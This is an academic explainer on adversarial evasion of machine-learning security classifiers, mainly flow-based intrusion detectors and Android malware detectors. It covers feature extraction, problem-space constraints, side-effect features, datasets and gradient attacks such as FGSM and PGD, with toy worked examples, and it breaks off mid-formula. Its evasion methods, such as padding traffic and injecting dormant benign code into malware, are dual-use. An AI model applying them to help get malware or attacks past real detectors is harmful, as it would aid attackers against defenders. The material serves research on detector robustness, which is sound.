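# Realisability of adversarial examples against non-image security classifiers

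## Classifiers that read tables and network traffic, and how they are attacked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. In the familiar cases, slight changes to a photograph's pixel values change the model's label, although a person still sees a cat. Many security classifiers instead take a row of numbers that another program has computed from network traffic, a card payment or a software file. Attack algorithms can alter such a row as easily as a photograph, but it is much less clear that anyone could produce the traffic or file that the altered row describes. An adversarial example is realisable when the attacker can produce a real object that the classifier still misclassifies and that still serves its purpose.

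The main setting here is network intrusion detection, in which a system monitors traffic and raises an alert at signs of an attack. Many such systems compare traffic with signatures, which are recorded patterns of earlier attacks. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that signatures cause few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has catalogued, while systems that model normal behaviour and flag departures from it can catch new attacks but raise more false alarms. The field adopted machine learning partly to spare experts the constant work of updating rules.

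### From packets to a verdict

Computers exchange data in packets, and a busy network carries too many for a classifier to examine one at a time. Most detectors in this literature therefore work on flows, where a flow is the set of packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection. According to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, packets usually belong to the same flow if they share a source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Some tools record each direction separately, while others combine both directions in one record. Flow records leave out the packets' contents, so detectors can use them even when the traffic is encrypted.

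Feature extraction is the step that turns the grouped packets into numbers. Take a small flow of 10 packets that carry 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds over TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. A simple extraction program would write this row:

| Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Duration (s) | Packets per second | TCP | UDP | ICMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

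The last columns use one-hot encoding, which represents a category as several 0/1 columns, exactly one of which is 1. Numbering the protocols 1, 2 and 3 would need only one column, but it would place UDP halfway between TCP and ICMP, although the protocols have no natural order.

Extraction discards information, so different traffic can produce the same row. Ten packets of 600 bytes give this row, and so do five packets of 100 bytes and five of 1,100. Some rows could not come from any traffic, such as one with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes in total and a mean packet size of 700 bytes.

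Different tools may also compute different values for the same feature from the same raw data, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025). One reason is the rule for ending a flow. Standard flow meters close a long-running flow after a fixed time and open a new record. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that CICFlowMeter, a tool behind several popular datasets, has no standard rule of this kind. The same long connection can therefore become one row in one tool's output and several in another's.

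*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) trained four detectors of kinds now common on 82 flow features: two tree ensembles (Random Forest and XGBoost), a small convolutional network and a transformer adapted to tables. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the mean packet size is below 450. The Random Forest averaged the outputs of 100 trees, while XGBoost added 300 trees one after another, each correcting the errors so far. An attacker can use a neural network's gradient to work out which way to change each feature, because the network's output changes smoothly with its input. This doesn't work on a tree ensemble, whose output stays flat until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, leaving no useful gradient.

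Each of these models produces a score, and a cut-off turns the score into "benign" or "malicious". Zaro set every cut-off so that about 1% of benign flows would raise an alarm, and all four detectors then caught at least 99.9% of flows from attack types they had trained on. Zaro treats these figures as upper bounds because near-identical flows from the same attack session appeared in both the training and test data.

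Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Goldschmidt and Chudá give the example of a network with one attack flow for every 100 benign ones. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign flows would raise 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. A defender who is missing attacks that evade the detector therefore cannot simply lower the cut-off, because that would also flag more benign flows.

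### What counts as an attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training. In an evasion attack, the only kind relevant here, the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained and in use.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the standard definition, which comes from work on images. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its true label. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

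f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The first condition is that the model is wrong. The second is that x′ lies within ε of x, where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Neither condition requires that x′ correspond to real packets or that the attack still work.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for one label chosen in advance. For a detector that only separates benign from malicious, the two are the same, because the only wrong label for an attack flow is "benign". They differ when the detector also names the type of attack, as the models in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) did. Making such a model label a port scan as a flood of junk traffic counts as an untargeted success, even though the detector still raises an alarm.

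The p in the formula specifies the distance measure. L0 counts the columns that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change in any column.

Suppose an attack changes the example flow from 6,000 to 6,060 bytes and from 2 to 2.5 seconds, and leaves the other columns alone. The L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is √(60² + 0.5²), or about 60.002, and the L-infinity distance is 60. The change in duration barely affects the last two distances, even though duration grew by 25% and bytes by only 1%.

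For this reason experimenters usually rescale the columns before they measure anything. A budget is then almost uninformative about the size of a change unless the scaling is also reported. Zaro took logarithms of the features, divided each by its spread, and applied L-infinity budgets from 0.05 to 0.5. A budget of 0.05 lets an attack multiply or divide a typical modifiable feature by about 1.18, a budget of 0.2 by about 1.9, and a budget of 0.5 by about 5. If the byte count behaved like the typical feature, a budget of 0.2 would let the 6,000 bytes become anything from roughly 3,200 to 11,400. The factors also differ widely between features. At a budget of 0.5, the middle half of them ranged from 2.4 to 13.

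Attacks also differ in what they require the attacker to see:

- A white-box attack uses the model's internals, such as the gradients of a neural network or the thresholds in a set of trees.
- A score-based attack sees only the model's numerical confidence for each input. If a longer duration moves the score for "malicious" from 0.93 to 0.88, the attacker knows that the change helped.
- A decision-based attack sees only the final label. The same change returns "malicious" both times, and the attacker learns only that the flow has not yet crossed the boundary.

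NIST groups the last two as black-box attacks and adds a grey-box category between them and full knowledge. One grey-box case is especially relevant to security: the attacker does not have the model but knows which features the extraction program computes. An attacker may also build a substitute model and attack that, hoping the same adversarial examples will work on the original. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users, and it says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. This reasoning applies better to a cloud service that answers every request than to an intrusion detector, which sends its alerts to the defender.

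### Why a row is not an image

The fields in a row of a security table generally hold different kinds of values with different ranges, and an attacker usually can't set each one without regard to the rest. In an image, every pixel holds a brightness value in the same range, commonly 0 to 255, and an attacker who controls the file can set any pixel independently.

The columns in a table can hold different types of data. One row of the NSL-KDD dataset, printed by FKIE-CAD, a research group at Germany's Fraunhofer FKIE institute, begins 0, tcp, http, SF, 281, 1951. These are the duration, the protocol, the service, a code for how the connection ended, and the bytes sent each way. One-hot encoding turns the categories into numbers, and an attack built for pixels will treat them like any other numbers. It might set TCP to 0.7 and UDP to 0.3 in this row, though a packet can't be part TCP and part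 UDP. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), unconstrained attacks put values as high as 247,739 into the one-hot columns of a single categorical feature, which should sum to 1.

Attackers cannot change every feature. Under Zaro's rule, they control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim answers or how the protocol software frames the exchange. This left 42 of the 82 features open to change and excluded the server's responses, the protocol fields and the TCP flags (markers that open, close or reset a connection). However, the 42 include the flow's duration and its overall size and rate, which depend partly on the victim's replies when a record covers both directions. An attacker can influence these values but not set them.

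Other columns are calculated from the columns around them. In the example flow, the mean packet size is bytes divided by packets, and the rate is packets divided by duration. If an attack stretches the duration to 2.5 seconds, the rate must fall to 4, and leaving it at 5 makes the flow impossible. Some constraints are logical rather than arithmetical. Sheatsley and colleagues note that certain network services run only over certain protocols. Credit data has both kinds of constraint, and Dyrmishi and colleagues give the arithmetical example of a total debt column that must equal mortgage debt plus card debt.

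Some papers use a perturbation budget to represent stealth, and others use it to represent what the attacker can do. For images, a small distance is a proxy for a change that a person cannot see. People don't look at flow records that way, so Sheatsley and colleagues dropped human perception as a guide and measured L0, because an attacker may control only a few features. Zaro used L-infinity to represent what a sender could plausibly do, and judged that a sender could roughly double a typical feature. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) defines "imperceptible" to mean that altered rows stay statistically consistent with the original dataset, and shows that a standard image attack fails that test on Adult, a table of census records.

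None of these distances measures changes in meaning very well. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to a loan application in which one entry changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The L0 distance is 1, the smallest possible, but the applicant is now a worse risk, so the model's output should change. Large changes can also leave an attack intact. Waiting a minute before sending the last packet would multiply the duration of the example flow by about thirty, but many attacks would work just as well.

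### The datasets, and what they allow an experiment to check

Much of the research relies on a few public datasets, only some of which include the recorded packets. An experimenter who has the packets can alter the traffic, rerun feature extraction and see what row it produces. If the dataset contains only a table, the experimenter can only check whether an altered row obeys rules about types, ranges and relations between features.

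| Dataset | Collected | Extracted table | Raw packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | about 148,500 records, 41 features plus labels | not in the release |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 2,540,044 records, 49 features including the label | yes, 100 GB |
| CIC-IDS2017 | July 2017 | 3.1 million flows, about 80 features | yes, 56.4 million packets |

NSL-KDD is by far the oldest. In 1998 the US defence research agency DARPA emulated an Air Force network and recorded nine weeks of traffic. KDD Cup 1999 reduced those recordings to connection records, each of which summarises the TCP packets passing between two addresses from a defined start to a defined end, according to FKIE-CAD's *KDD Cup 1999* entry. NSL-KDD is KDD Cup 1999 with the duplicate records removed. The DARPA packets still exist, but the records can't be reliably matched to them, because the records mix network data with data from the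 machines under attack, and Goldschmidt and Chudá cite findings that the records and the packets do not agree. UNB, the Canadian university that published NSL-KDD, concedes that the dataset may not represent real networks well. Its page now carries a notice that the dataset is not available, though unofficial copies circulate.

The University of New South Wales generated the traffic in UNSW-NB15 with a commercial testing tool and published the packet captures alongside the table of features. It extracted the features with two existing traffic analysers and twelve purpose-written algorithms, so anyone who alters the packets needs all of these to get rows comparable to the originals.

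CIC-IDS2017 covers five days of staged office traffic and attacks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page offers both the full packets and the CICFlowMeter output, and *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) describes a further file that links the raw flows to their labels. This makes the dataset nearly ideal for checking realisability, but CICFlowMeter had faults. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that a timing error made it split TCP connections in the wrong place, and that it miscalculated and duplicated features. Other researchers later repaired the tool and reran it on the original packets, and Zaro used one of these corrected releases. Goldschmidt and Chudá examined 45 papers published at leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. They found that 29%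 used CIC-IDS2017, more than any other public dataset, and that most of those used the original version. An attack that succeeds against that version may do so partly because of the tool's errors.

Experiments on recorded packets are limited because the replies are fixed. If an experimenter delays or enlarges a packet in a capture, the victim's reply stays the same, even if a live server would have responded differently.

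The choice of dataset limits what even a careful experiment can show. Sheatsley and colleagues learned from the training rows of NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 which combinations of values occur together, and restricted their attacks to those combinations. They still reached misclassification rates above 95%, which is good evidence that rules about which values can appear together in a row do not protect a detector by themselves. But the NSL-KDD release contains no packets for testing whether the altered rows correspond to traffic that a machine could send.

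## What it takes for an adversarial example to be realisable

A row can contain only combinations of values that occur in real data and still not correspond to any actual traffic. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out what else an attacker needs. Its main case is Android malware, but its definitions also cover images, audio, PDF files and network traffic, and later papers on intrusion detection have adopted them.

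### Why an altered row is not yet an attack

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of real objects the problem space, and the set of vectors a classifier can read the feature space. Feature extraction is a function φ from real objects to vectors. For a packet sequence z with row x,

φ(z) = x.

Modifying the feature row produces some x′ that the detector labels benign. To use it, the attacker has to invert the feature extractor φ, finding packets z′ for which φ(z′) = x′. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is usually impossible to solve, because some rows don't correspond to any traffic, while others correspond to many different packet sequences and the attacker can't tell from the row which of them would still carry out the network attack.

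Images largely avoid the problem of turning altered features back into a real input, because an attacker can round altered pixel values to whole numbers and save them as a picture. Neural networks do compute further features from the pixels, and that step has no inverse either, but it is differentiable, so an attacker can trace the gradient back to the pixels. An attacker can't do this with a program that groups packets into flows, counts them and closes a flow after a timeout, because no gradient passes through it.

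Suppose an Android malware detector represents each app as a row of data, with a 1 if the app uses a certain sensor. An attack on the row can change the 1 to 0, but making the same change on a phone means deleting the sensor from the app, which may disable the malicious function. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*. They also found that retraining a detector on altered rows did little against altered apps.

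In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey of attacks on detectors for Windows programs, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) warn that a detector may still catch a file that corresponds exactly to an adversarial row x′. Taken literally, this can't happen, because a detector that labels x′ benign will do the same for any file that produces exactly x′. The warning makes sense when the match is only approximate, or when the attacker has guessed wrongly which features the detector extracts. In both cases the attacker has to check the label again on the finished file.

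### Four constraints on the real object

Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the attack on the object. The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to z, and succeeds if

f(φ(T(z))) = benign and T(z) ⊨ Γ.

Here f is the classifier, ⊨ means "satisfies", and Γ stands for four constraints:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. A sender can pad, delay or add packets, but can't delete the server's replies.
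- *Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests, and z and T(z) count as equivalent if they give the same result on all of them.
- *Plausibility* means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a genuine one. Checking this usually takes human judges.
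- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the changes survive whatever the defender does to the object before classifying it, such as stripping unused code from a program or filtering noise from a recording.

The semantics constraint is only as strong as the tests used to check it. If the only test is whether a connection opens, an exploit that connects and then fails will pass. The preprocessing constraint is stricter than an attacker needs, because it requires every expected preprocessing step A to leave the object unchanged: A(T(z)) = T(z). Every router lowers a counter in the packets it forwards, so no forwarded packet satisfies the constraint, even though few attacks would depend on that counter.

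The paper compares ten earlier attacks under these headings. Three did not explicitly consider preprocessing, and four more were not robust to some form of it that their papers discussed.

### Side-effect features

Suppose an attack on the example flow finds that the detector would answer "benign" if the mean packet size were 550 instead of 600, with everything else the same. No traffic fits that description, since 10 packets and 6,000 bytes give a mean of 600. The attacker has to change something else as well, and there are several ways to do it:

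| | Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Duration (s) | Packets per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 2 | 5 |
| Row the attacker wants | 10 | 6,000 | 550 | 2 | 5 |
| Add two 300-byte packets | 12 | 6,600 | 550 | 2 | 6 |
| Add one 50-byte packet | 11 | 6,050 | 550 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Cut 50 bytes from each packet | 10 | 5,500 | 550 | 2 | 5 |

Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as a vector η. If δ is the change the attacker wanted, the real object has the features

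φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

With two extra packets, δ is a decrease of 50 in the mean packet size, and η is an increase of 2 packets, 600 bytes and 1 packet per second. With one extra packet, η is much smaller.

Side effects can undo the attack. Suppose the detector computes 0.02 × (mean packet size − 580) + 0.4 × (packets − 10) and raises an alarm when the result is above zero. The original flow scores 0.4, which sets off the alarm, and the row the attacker wants scores −0.6. Adding two packets raises that score to 0.2, so the detector still catches the flow. Adding only one raises it to −0.2, and the flow evades detection. With a different detector, the extra packets might have helped the attacker.

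This is one reason for an attacker to aim well past the decision boundary. A row that only just crosses it can end up on either side once the side effects are added. The most confidently benign row that the rules allow leaves some margin for those effects, although the real object can never be more confidently benign than that row.

The clearest evidence of how large side effects get in practice comes from Android. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that copies code from benign apps into malicious ones. Against the detector DREBIN, the attack's planning step counted an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps averaged 20.7. Most of the excess came from supporting code that the copying tool imported along with the chosen pieces.

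Pierazzi and colleagues argue that attackers generally can't compute side effects in advance when features and objects differ as much as they do in software. Scano and colleagues disagree, at least for DREBIN. Their changes are much smaller, and they could work out by simple text matching which features each change switches on or off. They record these effects in a matrix. Flow features seem to fall between these two cases. An attacker who knows the extraction tool can run it on a planned packet sequence to see the side effects, but has to guess the victim's replies when planning the sequence.

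### When a feature-space attack implies a real one

Most experiments never modify the real object. They instead constrain the row with permitted ranges, columns that must stay fixed, arithmetic relations and a perturbation budget. Let Ω be the set of these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems relating attacks under Ω to attacks under Γ.

By the first theorem, a feature-space attack is necessary. If there is a T such that T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) = benign, then

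there is a δ ⊨ Ω such that f(x + δ) = benign.

Subtracting the original row from the features of the altered traffic gives a δ that fools the detector. The proof holds only if Ω permits this δ. The paper assumes that Γ determines Ω, which ensures that the rules on rows never forbid a change that could occur in a real object.

By the second theorem, a feature-space attack is also sufficient if, in addition,

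for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T such that T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

In words, every permitted change to the row has a real transformation that can produce it without leaving side effects. The adversarial δ is a permitted change, so some real transformation can produce it.

This condition is stronger than an attack needs, since it would be enough for the one adversarial δ to be producible. Pierazzi and colleagues require every δ to be producible because an attacker may not know which transformation leads to a given row, so the theorem is partly about what the attacker knows.

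Their proof builds the attack one feature at a time, assuming that the attacker can set any feature to any value without changing the rest. This is true of pixels but not of any of the five numerical columns in the example flow. Changing the packets or bytes changes the mean, changing the duration changes the rate, and neither the mean nor the rate can change by itself. The theorem could still hold for flows, but only with rules that treat the linked columns together, so that Ω admits a row with 11 packets, 6,050 bytes, a mean of 550 and a rate of 5.5, and rejects the row in which only the mean has changed. A corollary covers the case where the condition holds for only some features, and the attacker can then limit the search to those.

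### What happens when the rules are wrong

Both theorems depend on how well Ω matches what real objects can do. An experimenter can get this wrong by forbidding changes that an attacker could make, by allowing rows that no object could produce, or by doing both. What a result then means depends on the kind of mistake:

| Rules on the row | If an adversarial row exists | If no adversarial row exists |
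|---|---|---|
| Match reality exactly | A real attack exists | No real attack exists |
| Too tight: forbid some real changes | A real attack exists | A real attack may still exist |
| Too loose: allow some impossible rows | There may be no real attack | No real attack exists |
| Too tight in places, too loose in others | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The right-hand column also assumes a complete search. An attack algorithm that finds nothing may simply have missed an adversarial row that was there.

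Zaro's experiment is an ordinary example of the last row of the table, because its rules are both too tight and too loose. After each attack step, Zaro clipped every value to the range in the training data, rounded the features that must be whole numbers, and put each minimum, mean and maximum in order. Clipping is too tight because a sender can make a connection last longer than any in the training data by waiting. The perturbation budget is also too tight, as is the rule that features of the server's responses stay fixed, since a changed request may bring a different reply. The rules are too loose because they leave out most of the arithmetic that links one feature to another.

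Zaro measured how often the altered rows broke such relations, and repeated the experiment with eight of them enforced. Zaro notes that even enforcing these relations does not guarantee that a row corresponds to a real packet sequence. For the two tree ensembles, Zaro also replaced the step-by-step attacks with an exact search, which confirmed that the ensembles were hard to evade. This solves the problem of incomplete search only inside the permitted region, so it does not cover an attacker who can multiply a duration by thirty.

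Some papers that use loose rules acknowledge the consequences. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applied five attacks to phishing and network data within an L-infinity budget and enforced no other rules. Its discussion treats the two kinds of data differently, because an attacker writes the phishing address and directly controls most of its structure, but can't freely change flow features that are fixed functions of other features. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) altered flow features without enforcing protocol rules, and describes the result as "model-space vulnerability" rather than as evidence of realisable traffic. The term is fair, because the result gives information about the model's decision boundary but doesn't establish whether an attacker could produce traffic that crosses it.

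*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on attacks against industrial networks, credits Pierazzi and colleagues with explaining why feature-space success rates "systematically overestimate realisable ones". This is true when the rules on feature changes are loose, but a tight budget can lead to an underestimate because it excludes real attacks that make large changes.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

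An altered row that someone describes as "valid" or "realistic" may have any of four properties, each harder to achieve than the one before.

A row is well-formed if every value has the right type and range. For example, counts are whole numbers, durations are not negative, and exactly one protocol column is 1. The row the attacker wanted above, with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 550, is well-formed, and each number is ordinary on its own.

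A row is consistent if it obeys the stated relations between its features, so a row whose numbers contradict each other is not consistent. "Valid" covers well-formed and consistent rows, always relative to rules that somebody wrote down.

An object is producible if this attacker can actually make it. Passing the usual consistency rules doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the extraction program also records the smallest and largest packet, and take this row:

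| Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Smallest packet | Largest packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 600 | 100 | 620 |

The mean equals bytes divided by packets, and it lies between the smallest and largest packet sizes. But one of the ten packets has 100 bytes and the other nine have at most 620 each, so no ten packets could produce this row, because their total would be at most 5,680 bytes, less than the row's byte count.

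An experimenter could add a rule that catches this case, then another for the standard deviation, and so on, but even a complete set of arithmetical rules wouldn't account for the network. For example, a row might describe a completed TCP connection with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a duration of 0.05 seconds. Packet sizes that fit these totals are easy to find. However, TCP opens with an exchange in which each side waits for the other, so an attacker whose round trip to the victim takes 0.1 seconds can't finish in 0.05, though a machine in the victim's building could. Whether a row is producible therefore depends on who is attacking and from where, which no rule about the row alone can capture.

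The last property is that the object still works. Cutting 50 bytes from each packet gives a consistent row, anyone can send the packets, and the only side effect is a lower byte count. The attack still works if the missing 500 bytes were padding, but it fails if they were part of the code that exploits the server. In that case the detector's "benign" label is arguably correct, since the traffic no longer does any harm, and a count of successful evasions should not include it. Slowing a flood of junk traffic until the server can easily handle it also makes the attack fail.

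Ling and colleagues distinguish three similar requirements for Windows programs. An altered program must follow the file format, run, and remain malicious. A file can follow the format but crash on launch, or run normally but no longer do what made it malware.

To be realisable, an object must work and still evade the detector. The flow with two extra packets may carry out the attack, but under the example score above it sets off the alarm, so it is not realisable.

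### The test on Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested whether strict constraints make attacks too hard to matter, using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They attacked two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN checks an app for components such as permissions, web addresses and system calls, and adds up a weight for each one it finds. Sec-SVM, a hardened variant of DREBIN, spreads the weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features.

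The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the detector. The attack copied code from benign apps into malware and arranged for the copied code never to run. Each of the four constraints shaped the design. The attack only added code. The malware should behave as before because the copied code stays inactive. The copied code looks plausible because it comes from real apps, and the conditions that keep it inactive are hard for an automatic cleaning program to recognise.

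Every app that the attack managed to build evaded its detector, but this 100% success rate excludes the 10.5% to 26.7% of apps on which the copying tool failed. The failure rate depended on the detector and on how far past the boundary the attack aimed. Making the changes took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

An earlier Android study set a perturbation budget of at most 20 features. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that evading Sec-SVM required changing more than 50 features on average, so an experiment with the 20-feature limit would make Sec-SVM look safe. Real malware authors face no such limit, because they can add a large block of code almost as easily as a small one.

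The evidence that the altered apps still worked was much weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that the method preserved behaviour by design, and checked that the apps installed and started on an emulator. When Scano and colleagues ran the released code on 100 apps, it built only 4 against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, and none of the 4 ran properly. They traced these failures to two faults. After they fixed the first, all 100 apps built and installed, but none of the 50 they tested ran. After they fixed the second, all 50 ran.

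They then ran each altered app and its original on a physical phone and compared the calls each made to the operating system. According to the paper's results table, 32 of the 50 altered apps still made the original's calls (the text gives 38). This check can wrongly fail an app. It failed 4 of the 50 apps from Scano and colleagues' own attack, two because the monitoring tool lost track of the app and two because the repackaging software broke the app even with no changes made. Even allowing for such errors, 32 of 50 is far fewer than an attack that preserved behaviour by design should achieve.

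Better engineering closed most of the gap. Scano and colleagues built an attack that, with full knowledge of both detectors, evaded them every time. It changed an average of 1.0 features against DREBIN and 6.2 against Sec-SVM, and left 46 of 50 apps working by the stricter test. So the main conclusion of 2019 holds up, that an attacker can produce attacks that respect the constraints in large numbers, though the original experiment is weaker evidence for it than the 100% result suggests.

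The attacker also does not need full knowledge of the target. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose which pieces of benign code to add, using only the target's final label. It succeeded on an average of 78.8% of attempts across seven Android detectors. The method assumes that the effect of each added piece on the features is known in advance. Scano and colleagues found a gap between planned and actual features, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption, at least for code copied with the original tool.

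It is less clear how much of this applies to network traffic. An Android app can contain code that never runs, so an attacker can add benign features with almost no effect on the app's behaviour. Network traffic has no close equivalent, because every extra packet takes time to send, adds to the packet and byte totals, and may reach the victim's software. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that packet-level attacks are realisable.

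### Plausibility when nobody reads the traffic

Of the four constraints, plausibility has the weakest claim on network traffic, since people do not normally look at flows one by one.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the general objection before the Android work. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, they argued that researchers had taken for granted that an attacker must hide the changes from human eyes. Their counterexample is someone illegally streaming a boxing match who wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, and will tolerate cropping or an added border as long as they can watch the fight. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve. In one category, the input must carry a working payload, such as malware, and human perception may play no part.

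Scano and colleagues apply this objection to the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, arguing that fooling a detector is a different goal from fooling an analyst and that nobody had tested with human judges whether the altered Android apps looked inconspicuous. They therefore drop plausibility as a strict requirement.

For an intrusion detector this seems right as a default. If the flow with one extra 50-byte packet raises no alert, it doesn't matter that an expert would have found the packet odd. But analysts may go through stored traffic after a break-in, which matters to an attacker who needs to stay hidden for months. Other automatic systems may also inspect the same packets, and a signature system might flag padding that a flow-based detector never sees. A general requirement that the traffic look natural is too vague to test, but an experiment can cover both cases by stating who or what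 else examines the traffic, and when.

Scano and colleagues would also relax the requirement of robustness to preprocessing, arguing that no machine-learning malware detector performs the cleaning steps that would defeat such attacks. That argument is weaker for networks, where ordinary equipment changes traffic for reasons unrelated to machine learning. A proxy, for example, accepts the sender's connection and opens its own to the server. A detector behind the proxy sees packets with sizes and timing set by the proxy, so the extra 50-byte packet may no longer be there.

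## Gradient and iterative attacks, and why their outputs are often invalid

Most of the attack algorithms in intrusion-detection experiments come from image research. They start from a row the classifier labels correctly and search for a nearby row it mislabels, with no information about which rows real traffic could produce. Wang, in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, ran several of these algorithms against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD. They are still the usual baselines. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) gives two of them, FGSM and PGD, as its examples of attacks that compute a separate change for each flow.

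### One signed gradient step

A network's loss J(x, y) measures how wrong its output is for an input x with true label y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

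The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per column. The entry is positive if a small increase in that column would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. The formula keeps only the sign of each entry, so every column with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this crude step works because neural networks behave linearly enough to share a weakness of linear models. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the step changes the output by εmn, so its effect grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. On images of handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.25, the step raised one simple classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a neural network's to 89.4%.

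To apply the step to the example flow, first scale its columns by dividing them by assumed maximums of 25 packets, 20,000 bytes, 1,500 bytes per packet, 10 seconds and 20 packets per second. Then take a simple detector that multiplies each scaled column by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts 2.11, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. The original flow scores 0.24. Its true label is "malicious", so the loss rises as the score falls, and FGSM lowers the columns with positive weights and raises the others. With ε = 0.1, the result is:

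| | Packets | Bytes | Mean packet size | Duration (s) | Packets per second | TCP | UDP | ICMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +1 | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Original, scaled | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, scaled | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Altered, original units | 7.5 | 8,000 | 450 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The score drops to −0.76, so the detector classifies the row as benign. But no traffic could produce this row. It has 7.5 packets, its protocol is 0.9 TCP and 0.1 UDP, and its ICMP value is negative. The mean packet size is 450, but 8,000 bytes divided by 7.5 packets is about 1,067. The rate is 3 packets per second, but it should be 2.5.

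Making the row valid undoes the attack. If the attacker keeps the new byte count and duration, rounds the packets to 8, restores the protocol columns, and recalculates the mean and the rate, the mean becomes 1,000 and the score becomes 0.64, a stronger alarm than the original flow's. FGSM had increased the bytes, reduced the packets and lowered the mean, a combination that no flow can have.

### Many small steps

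The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y))).

The clipping function keeps each value within ε of the original and within the pixel range of 0 to 255. BIM recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can follow a curved decision boundary where a single large step would go the wrong way. The example detector is linear, so its gradient never changes direction, and ten steps of 0.01 would produce the same row as one step of 0.1.

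Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, which changes each pixel by one brightness level per step, so every intermediate result was still an image. In the scaled flow, a step of 0.01 changes the packet count by a quarter of a packet, and a real flow cannot contain a fraction of a packet.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has almost the same formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

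xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

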